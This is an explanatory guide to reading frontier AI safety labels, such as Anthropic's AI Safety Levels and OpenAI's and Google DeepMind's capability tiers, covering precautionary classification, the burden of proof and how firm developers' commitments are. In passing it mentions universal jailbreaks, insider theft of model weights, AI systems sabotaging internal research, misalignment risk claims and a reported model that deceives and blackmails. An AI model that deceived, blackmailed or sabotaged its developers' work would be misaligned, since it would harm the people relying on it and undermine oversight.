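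Even the same standard could require different things for different users. Under Version 2.0, a model open to everyone had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring. Because a company could offer one model in two ways under ASL-3, with quite different protections, readers need to know which deployment a statement covers.

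What a level covers can also change while its name stays the same. Until May 2025, the only insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard expressly excluded from the attackers it protects against were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, is more likely to lead to that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reasoning may well be right, but from 14 May the same label, "ASL-3 Security", covered fewer kinds of attacker than before.

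### Since February 2026: present protections

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite, included an appendix on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In Version 3.4's appendix, the term distinguishes between the current levels of protection that Anthropic maintains for existing models. For future capabilities, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should address.

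In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned to explain the ASL-4 standards in a later update, but the next version dropped the approach. An older article that describes a future model as "likely to need ASL-4" therefore refers to a list of controls that the policy never specified.

Version 3.4 refers to "ASL-3 protections" in connection with two very different capability thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections, which include classifiers (separate AI models that screen for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. The second threshold covers models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading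 specialists in creating new weapons. For these, Anthropic plans protections "at least as strong", applied to a wider set of uses. Two models under ASL-3 protections could therefore have very different capabilities.

Readers now have to look to the company's arguments for evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a series of numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It is supported by four narrower claims, two of which reach only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Unlike an ASL number, this breakdown lets a critic examine whether the four weaker claims together support the stronger one. The answer depends on how far they rest on the same evidence.

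The change makes compliance harder to verify, because people may disagree about whether an argument is strong, while an outsider with enough access can check a list of controls item by item. Anthropic concedes in Version 3.4 that one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation may differ greatly from another's.

Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, appears to have still been current in mid-November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported in early November that Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over frontier model development. Later statements may refer to a newer version, so it's worth checking for one first.

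### A threshold that no single model has met

A capability threshold need not apply to a particular model. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research and development. Yet in the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks.) Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true.

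Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

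Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the "effective" scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" this. The company based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold here therefore applies to a rate of progress, which is partly a forecast, and the system cards don't identify a model that crossed it.

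The definition had also changed twice that year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, it addressed a case that had come up in discussion by specifying that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but other factors held the overall rate steady or slowed it. Someone who quotes a "doubling" without the version number could mean any of these versions.

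Crossing the threshold also does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low. But METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

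### The three companies' labels side by side

OpenAI assigns High and Critical separately for each area of risk. Astra's Critical rating is for cybersecurity, so it doesn't indicate how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon. "High" is also a lower rating than it sounds, because it is now the lower of only two levels.

In the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, Critical Capability Levels also apply to one area at a time, and their names often include a number, as in "Cyber uplift level 1". Google uses "Critical" for all of these thresholds, while OpenAI uses it only for the higher of its two thresholds. A Google model can reach one of the newer Tracked Capability Levels without reaching a critical one.

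| Label | What it applies to | What triggers it | What it conveys about evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL (Version 3.4) | Protections that Anthropic maintains for existing models | Anthropic's plan for models at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Nothing by itself; Anthropic makes its arguments in Risk Reports |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | A model's ability in one area of risk | A judgement, after testing, that the model has reached or may have reached the threshold | Nothing about the safeguards; a separate Safeguards Report covers them |
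| Google's Critical Capability Level | A defined level of ability in one area, which a model may reach | An assessment that the model has reached it | Nothing by itself; Google then requires a safety case |

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to "High" is therefore one of its capability thresholds. These now have descriptive names, such as "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", that don't work well in headlines. That may be one reason people still use the ASL number.

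### Misread labels, and what their writers could have written

An article by AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, covered the version of the policy that stopped applying the term to models, but still said that Anthropic "grades its models" on the ASL scale. It added that all current Claude models "sit at ASL-2", meaning that they met baseline safety standards. The first claim treats a set of safeguards as a grade for the model. The second presents a requirement as an achievement, whereas Version 2.2 said that Anthropic's models "must meet" the ASL-2 standards. A more accurate sentence would be: "Anthropic requires the ASL-2 safeguards for all its current models, because it judges them to be well below the thresholds that call for more." AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, correctly describes the ASL-2 standards as something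 the policy requires for current models.

Anthropic has also applied the label to models since redefining it. Its changelog entry for March 2025, five months after the change, mentioned "ASL-N models", though the company was explaining why it had dropped a commitment from a time when models did have levels. "Models that require the ASL-N safeguards" would have fitted the new definition. The October 2024 entry has a clearer phrase, "models stored under ASL-2 safeguards", in which the number plainly describes the safeguards.

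The word "critical" can confuse readers because it is both a technical label and an ordinary adjective. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news story about the November filing, has a subheading about the "critical threshold" that activated Anthropic's security protocols. Anthropic has no threshold of that name, and a reader who knows OpenAI's scale could easily think a Claude model had reached that scale's top tier. The article itself is more careful, and explains that the decision does not mean AI can already improve itself autonomously. A more factual subheading would be "Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress, and has declared its own threshold met." The subheading also says that security protocols were activated, but according to Zinner the company was still "evaluating the implications".

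"Astra is a Critical model" means that OpenAI judges that Astra, suitably equipped, can by itself find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems. The label may mislead some readers into thinking that the release is reckless, and others into thinking that a model with such a serious label must come with strong protections.

### Why equal-sounding levels do not match

Two labels that both describe capabilities, rather than safeguards, can still set different thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons look almost identical, since both concern help for people with basic technical training. But OpenAI's covers creating a known threat, while Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen and useless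 advice on spreading it might be High at OpenAI but fall below Anthropic's threshold.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic asks whether the model could replace a rare specialist, from the design of the weapon to its release, and focuses on consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model that makes a leading virologist far more effective but can't replace one could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition and not Anthropic's.

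The companies also measure a model's help against different starting points. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example for its upper threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That later starting point already includes some help from chatbots, so the same model may seem to add less.

Numbers in labels can mislead as easily as words. In Version 3.4, the row on specialist-level weapons work refers to two numbered levels. Anthropic's own plan is for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while its recommendation for the whole industry would probably mean security roughly in line with "RAND SL4". These levels come from different scales, so SL4 is not one step above ASL-3. ASL-3 covers safeguards against both misuse and theft, while RAND's level covers only security. Google's "Cyber uplift level 1" belongs to a third scale.

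A ranked scale gives only the order of its own levels. A reader can't tell from the names whether OpenAI's step from High to Critical is larger than the step between two of Google's levels, or where either would fall on one of Anthropic's scales. To compare two companies' models, the reader has to ignore the labels and write down, for each kind of harm, who the model would help, what they could then do, and how much of that they could have done without the model.

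## Step two: find out how the model was placed in its tier

Two models can have the same label for different reasons. One developer may have seen its model do the dangerous thing, while another may have put its model in the higher tier because it could not rule the ability out, without having shown that the model has it. The second is called a precautionary classification. Several prominent labels of 2025 and early 2026 were precautionary, though press reports sometimes treated them as findings that the model had the ability. Readers can usually tell which kind a label is by looking for "precautionary" or "cannot rule out" in the opening pages of the system card.

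### Ruling an ability out and showing that it exists

Developers test for dangerous abilities with stand-ins, such as exam questions, written plans and simulated computer networks, because they can't ask a novice to grow a deadly pathogen to see whether a model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides these tests into two types. A rule-out test sets tasks that any dangerous model should manage, so a model that does badly is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that a model should pass only if it has the dangerous ability. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve "uplift" trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

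A model can therefore score too well for its developer to rule out danger, even though no one has shown that it is dangerous. This happens more often as models improve and the easier tests stop distinguishing between them. In one test of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten that score, so the company learned very little when the next model beat it too.

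Scores can exaggerate a model's ability as well as understate it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a model with web access may look up the answers instead of working them out.

### The burden of proof

When the results are inconclusive, the tier depends on who has to prove what. Under the policy that Anthropic had in force in May 2025, a model could stay under the ASL-2 safeguards only if the company showed that its abilities were "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. Anthropic had to do four things:

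- identify the most likely and most serious ways of causing harm, and argue convincingly that it had missed none that posed a substantial risk;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that any failures were due to the model and not to the test;
- try to draw the ability out with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without safety training;
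- forecast informally whether more training or better techniques would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The policy allowed for the possibility of a long period when models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

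OpenAI's framework starts with scores on automated tests. If a model scores below the marks OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend nothing further. Otherwise the group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or outside assessments. It also considers how sound the tests were.

The difference matters most when testing is poor, because evaluators who don't know how to get the best out of a model will record low scores. Under OpenAI's procedure, low scores are a reason to leave the model below High, although the group is free to distrust them. Careless testing could therefore help a model into the lower tier. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, low scores should have counted for little until the company had shown that they reflected the model's real limits, so careless testing should have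 kept a model out of the lower tier.

Both companies make the decision internally. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, and a second internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, then chose the safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. It ran no chemical tests and left the nuclear and radiological ones to a US government agency.

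One test was an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while the other groups also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

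| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, score relative to the control group | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the ability out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

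By Anthropic's own mark, the uplift from Opus 4 was acceptable. The company nevertheless decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule the ability out. This seems right, given how small the groups were. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, which is beyond both marks. The trial was also poorly suited to showing that the model *was* dangerous. With a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, so no group could have reached five. (Anthropic would also have accepted a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

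The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on one virology task but slightly below Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, which Anthropic considered an unreliable test because people graded it by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the path to a weapon. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Everyone in the uplift trial made critical errors too.

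Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the ASL-4 safeguards and left open whether it had crossed CBRN-3. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the company's tests supported its decision to activate ASL-3. The tests support a finding of "not ruled out", since one score was above the rule-in mark and another was close to the limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable. They would not have supported a finding that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon.

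The decision about Sonnet 4 also took judgement. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Its uplift score came from an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect the result to change.

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary and to start finding and fixing their faults. It also observed that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. Waiting for certainty about Opus 4 would have meant delaying the model or releasing it with weaker protections in the meantime. Anthropic reserved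 the right to return the model to ASL-2 if later tests showed that it did not need the stronger protections.

The rule on the burden of proof made the step compulsory once Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, although the company's announcement made it sound optional by saying that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The required safeguards are the same in both cases, but in the second nobody has found that the model is dangerous.

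Some news coverage missed this distinction. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that the company was classifying it as Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" More accurately, Anthropic had not been able to rule out such a risk.

### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), could not "say for sure" that the model had this ability but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky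 Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the classification as an example for other developers to follow.

OpenAI justified its High rating for gpt-5-thinking in almost the same words. By February 2026 it was applying the biological rating to a new model on the grounds that it had done so for the rest of the GPT-5 series. A precaution can become a standing classification this way, and readers of a later system card may mistake it for an established fact.

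That new model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first High rating in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills, so it chose a test for each:

- For finding and using advanced security flaws, the model attempted professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
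- For consistency, it attacked real flaws in web applications, in a public set of problems called CVE-Bench.
- For carrying an attack through from start to finish, it worked its way through a simulated network.

Each of the three tests had a "canary threshold", a score at which a model might have High capability. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The puzzles have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer use the tests to rule out High capability.

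The new model moved up a tier even though some of its improvements were small. OpenAI had left the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its operations were not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%, a difference of about one problem out of the 34 that OpenAI ran. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. The danger was not sudden either, since OpenAI had predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon cross the threshold.

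*Model Evaluation*, by the outside security company Irregular, found the model strong on well-defined single tasks, but the model completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Irregular described High as a "conservative deployment posture". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the doubt in the company's own documents when he posted that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). For Astra, by contrast, OpenAI stated outright what the model can do.

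### What the tier implies about the model: an invented example

In an example with invented figures, 300 of 1,000 new models have a certain dangerous ability, so the prior chance that any one of them has it is 30%. Their developers place a model in the upper tier whenever their tests fail to rule the ability out, which happens with 95% of the models that have the ability and 40% of those that don't.

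The upper tier then contains 285 capable models and 280 incapable ones, so a model there has about a 50% chance (285/565) of having the ability. That is up from 30% without the label, but far from proof. The lower tier contains 15 capable models and 420 incapable ones, so the chance there is about 3.4% (15/435). The lower label is much more informative, but it doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the ability.

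The table shows what happens with weaker tests, and with a rule that developers must demonstrate the ability before using the upper tier.

| Rule and quality of tests | Capable models in upper tier | Incapable models in upper tier | Chance of ability, upper tier | Chance of ability, lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not ruled out, original tests | 95% | 40% | 50% | 3.4% |
| Not ruled out, tests that often miss the ability | 70% | 40% | 43% | 17.6% |
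| Not ruled out, tests that clear few harmless models | 95% | 80% | 34% | 9.7% |
| Demonstrated | 50% | 2% | 91% | 17.9% |

When tests often miss the ability, the main harm is in the lower tier, where the number of capable models rises from 15 to 90. When tests clear few harmless models, the upper label becomes nearly meaningless, because only 34% of the models given it have the ability, hardly more than the original 30%. Requiring a demonstration makes the upper label far more reliable but leaves 150 capable models, half the total, without the stronger safeguards.

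Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving a capable model unprotected is 20 times as bad as protecting an incapable one, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that a model has the ability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. With the original tests, that chance is 3.4% for a lower-tier model, so the developers can reasonably leave the lower tier without the safeguards. In the other three rows it is above 4.8%, and the developers would do better to protect every model until they have improved their tests.

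These shares also depend on how common the ability is overall. If 60% of the models have it, then under the original tests 78% of upper-tier models and 11% of lower-tier models have it. A "ruled out" in a system card is therefore less reassuring for a newer, stronger generation of models, where the ability is probably more common.

### Ability and safeguards need separate evidence

None of this evidence shows whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's uplift trial used a model without safeguards, so it could not show how well a filter would stop an attacker. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore called for a Capability Report and a separate Safeguards Report, and OpenAI adopted the same division.

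A framework can be strict about testing a model's abilities and loose about testing its safeguards. Anthropic published numerical marks for several tests of Opus 4's abilities, but its policy expressly left open how many hours testers should spend attacking the safeguards, how much access they should have and what result would count as a pass. A developer could also do the reverse, spending months attacking its filter but little time deciding which models need one.

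Weak evidence about ability can do more harm than weak safeguards, because a model wrongly placed in the lower tier is as unprotected as Cedar. Suppose the upper-tier safeguards in the invented example fail against a determined attacker 10% of the time, whether or not the model has the ability. With the original tests, the chance that a model is both capable and exposed is about 5% in the upper tier and 3.4% in the unprotected lower tier, which is not much better. With tests that often miss the ability, the chance is about 4% in the upper tier and 17.6% in the lower, so the models that the developers labelled less dangerous are the greater risk.

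### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

A developer may also have reasons to prefer the lower tier. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 partly on the grounds that the old version gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold. Crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, so the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework created a similar incentive at the Critical level, where it called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

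This incentive can have an effect even if nobody lies. Someone has to decide when to stop testing, which version of a model to test and whether 2.53 is too close to 2.8. If the people who make these decisions would also bear the burden of a higher tier, they may repeatedly resolve doubts in favour of the lower tier.

Precautionary classification works against this. When doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards, a developer can't delay them by testing slowly or arguing that the evidence is incomplete. It also avoids the embarrassment of announcing that its product can help people build weapons. Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 even though a trial result was within its own acceptable limit, and OpenAI also chose them when in doubt about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

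This is evidence that the incentive can be overcome, but the consequences of admitting doubt in those cases were moderate. Anthropic had prepared its safeguards in advance, and all three products went on sale. A doubt that would stop a release or a training run is much harder to admit. The developer also still decides whether it is in doubt, and outsiders rarely learn when a generous reading of the results has kept a model in a lower tier.

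Anthropic's rewrite instead reduced what the company must do after declaring that a model has met a threshold. It dropped the implied commitment to pause and turned some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research and development, the company committed itself to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Less than nine months later, it told investors that it had met that threshold. One case proves little, but the timing fits the theory that developers declare more readily when a declaration obliges them to do less. The drawback is that a declaration now guarantees fewer protections, and, as GovAI points out, the public still depends largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

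## Step three: read what the tier obliges the developer to do

Once a developer has placed a model in a tier, its published policy determines which safeguards it must apply. These promises differ in what the developer agrees to do and in what would release it from the promise. To judge either, a reader can ask what would count as breaking the promise and whether anyone outside the company could tell.

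### Controls, outcomes and arguments

Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its developer could promise the public a list of controls: a filter on every request, approval from two employees before anyone copies the weights, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The developer breaks this promise if it drops any of them. Outsiders can check the rewards, because a reward scheme has to be public to work, and an inspector with access to the company can check the rest. But if the developer ran every control faithfully and attackers still got past them all, it would not have broken the promise.

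A developer that promises an outcome can choose its own methods but has to achieve the result. It might promise that its filter will let through no more than one in 2,000 serious attempts to obtain a weapon recipe. Outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken this promise. If researchers made 500 independent attempts and one succeeded, that would prove little, because a filter that just meets the limit would let through at least one attempt in about 22% of such trials. Five successes would be close to conclusive, because a filter within the limit would let through that many in fewer than one trial in 100,000. If the promised outcome has no number, as with "low risk", outsiders can't run even this test.

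The developer could also promise to argue convincingly that the model is safe enough. It breaks this promise if it offers no argument or a bad one. Critics can find flaws in a published argument, but whether the developer has kept its promise depends on who has to be convinced. If that person is the developer's own chief executive, the critics may be right about every flaw and still be unable to prove a breach.

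Anthropic's AI Safety Levels began in 2023 as lists of required controls. In October 2024 the company made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", in the words of its changelog. Since February 2026 it has asked for arguments about future models. Each change gave Anthropic's engineers more freedom to replace controls that no longer worked, but left outsiders with less to check.

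### How firm the promise is

The verb is usually the best clue to how firmly a developer is committed. Anthropic *will* publish a Risk Report every three to six months, an unconditional commitment whose breach would be easy to notice. Other commitments depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic will delay some models, but only if its competitors are far behind or have strong safeguards of their own. A stated plan describes what a company intends or expects to do, so missing it breaks no commitment. A recommendation to the industry uses "should" and does not commit the company to follow it.

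Even an unconditional commitment lasts only until the company amends it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep itself accountable. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

Some commitments that use "will" also allow an alternative. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits either to keep its practice consistent with the description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It adds that it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard without clearly breaching the commitment, but only if it disclosed the change.

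A developer can set a precise goal without firmly committing to meet it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The deadline and test made this goal more definite than many firm commitments, but Anthropic expressly does not treat its roadmap goals as "hard commitments", and it assessed for itself whether it had met this one.

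Firm duties in vague words are also common. Some statements that sound like rules are only proposals. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. By November, OpenAI described a safety review that its models already had to pass before advancing to the next stage.

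### One row of Anthropic's table

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a three-column table. The left column lists the capability thresholds, the middle column gives Anthropic's "plan as a company", and the right column gives its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". The row on non-novel chemical and biological weapons shows how much the firmness of the commitments can vary within a few lines.

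The left column defines the threshold and contains no promise about safeguards.

In the middle column, Anthropic writes that it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic labels the column a plan but calls its contents commitments in a footnote, and GovAI counts this one among the few that Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. The company lists the protections but adds that specifics may change as long as the measures remain equally or more robust. It could therefore close its bug bounty if it introduced something at least as robust, though outsiders would have difficulty judging whether the replacement met that standard.

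The minimum for filters is more definite. They must be at least as robust as Anthropic's initial Constitutional Classifiers. If attackers become more skilled, filters that meet this minimum may stop fewer of them, but Anthropic would still have kept this part of its promise.

Anthropic writes that it expects to meet the standard in the right column continuously but "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting. Meeting the standard requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. Anthropic thinks a developer will probably need to restrict the model's behaviour or detect misuse quickly, and make a strong case that people can't reliably keep getting around these measures. It also expects a developer to need precautions against opportunistic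 theft.

Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak that defeats Anthropic's filters, and it keeps working for a month. All the listed controls are still running, and the filters are no weaker than the originals. Anthropic could plausibly say it had kept its commitment to maintain those controls. It would probably have missed the right-hand standard, which it expected to meet but did not guarantee. It should still be candid with the public, because it has promised to discuss in its Risk Reports, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the recommended standards.

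Anthropic can reasonably decline to guarantee how attackers will behave. But it could guarantee what it controls, such as how quickly it will respond to a universal jailbreak or suspend the affected service. The public could check that guarantee whenever someone disclosed a jailbreak.

Anthropic also expects to meet the recommended standard for models whose misaligned goals could lead to serious sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel chemical and biological weapons. For automated research and development, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but it could lead the industry and still fall far short of its own recommendation.

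### RAND Security Level 4 and the competitor clauses

The recommendations on novel weapons and on automated research both call for security that would probably roughly match RAND Security Level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against state-level adversaries stealing model weights. Anthropic's old policy had planned to require similar security of the company itself, called the ASL-4 Security Standard. The new policy moved it into the recommendations.

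The recommended level of security also depends on politics, because Anthropic calibrates it to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Two developers in such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. The same model might therefore need less protection if there were a good international agreement.

This has mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its company plan for that threshold includes ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but not Level 4 security. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 security at that threshold but has not unconditionally committed to providing it.

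Anthropic attributes the gap between its plans and its recommendations to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, the company argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in July 2026 that this had not yet happened. An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

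- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying as needed.
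- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These clauses leave a large gap. Suppose four developers approach the threshold together, three with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Anthropic has no clear lead, and the one careless competitor means it can't say that all its competitors are safe, so nothing in the appendix requires it to delay. This may well be the normal situation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

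Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a clause applied. Anthropic decides whether its evidence about rivals' private work is "clear" or "strong", and admits that it will often lack the information. The trigger is also uncertain, since the policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic has declared that threshold met without identifying a model that crosses it.

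### A promise that changed while its label stayed the same

Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard from 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The revised standard expressly excludes, for example, a skilled engineer at the company who has no link to any government and decides to copy the weights for money. The previous version did not expressly exclude such a person.

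For weapons, the company reasoned that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft by an insider to give many people access to a model without safeguards. For models that could automate entry-level research, it thought the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

The first reason is plausible but incomplete. An employee who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix a stolen copy as it can fix a filter. The argument therefore relies on such theft being rare. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of it, but did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the older version of the standard.

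Critics also objected that month that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a journalist asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The journalist accepted that policies should change with new information, but argued that developers should clearly separate clarifications from broken promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had a defined process for updates, including board approval.

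The same objection applies to the insider edit. Anthropic listed both changes in its changelog, but someone who had read the 2024 standard and then saw the news that ASL-3 was active would have thought the company's promise was broader than it was. To avoid this mistake, a reader has to compare the standard on the day of a model's release with the version from a few months earlier.

### The end of the implied pause

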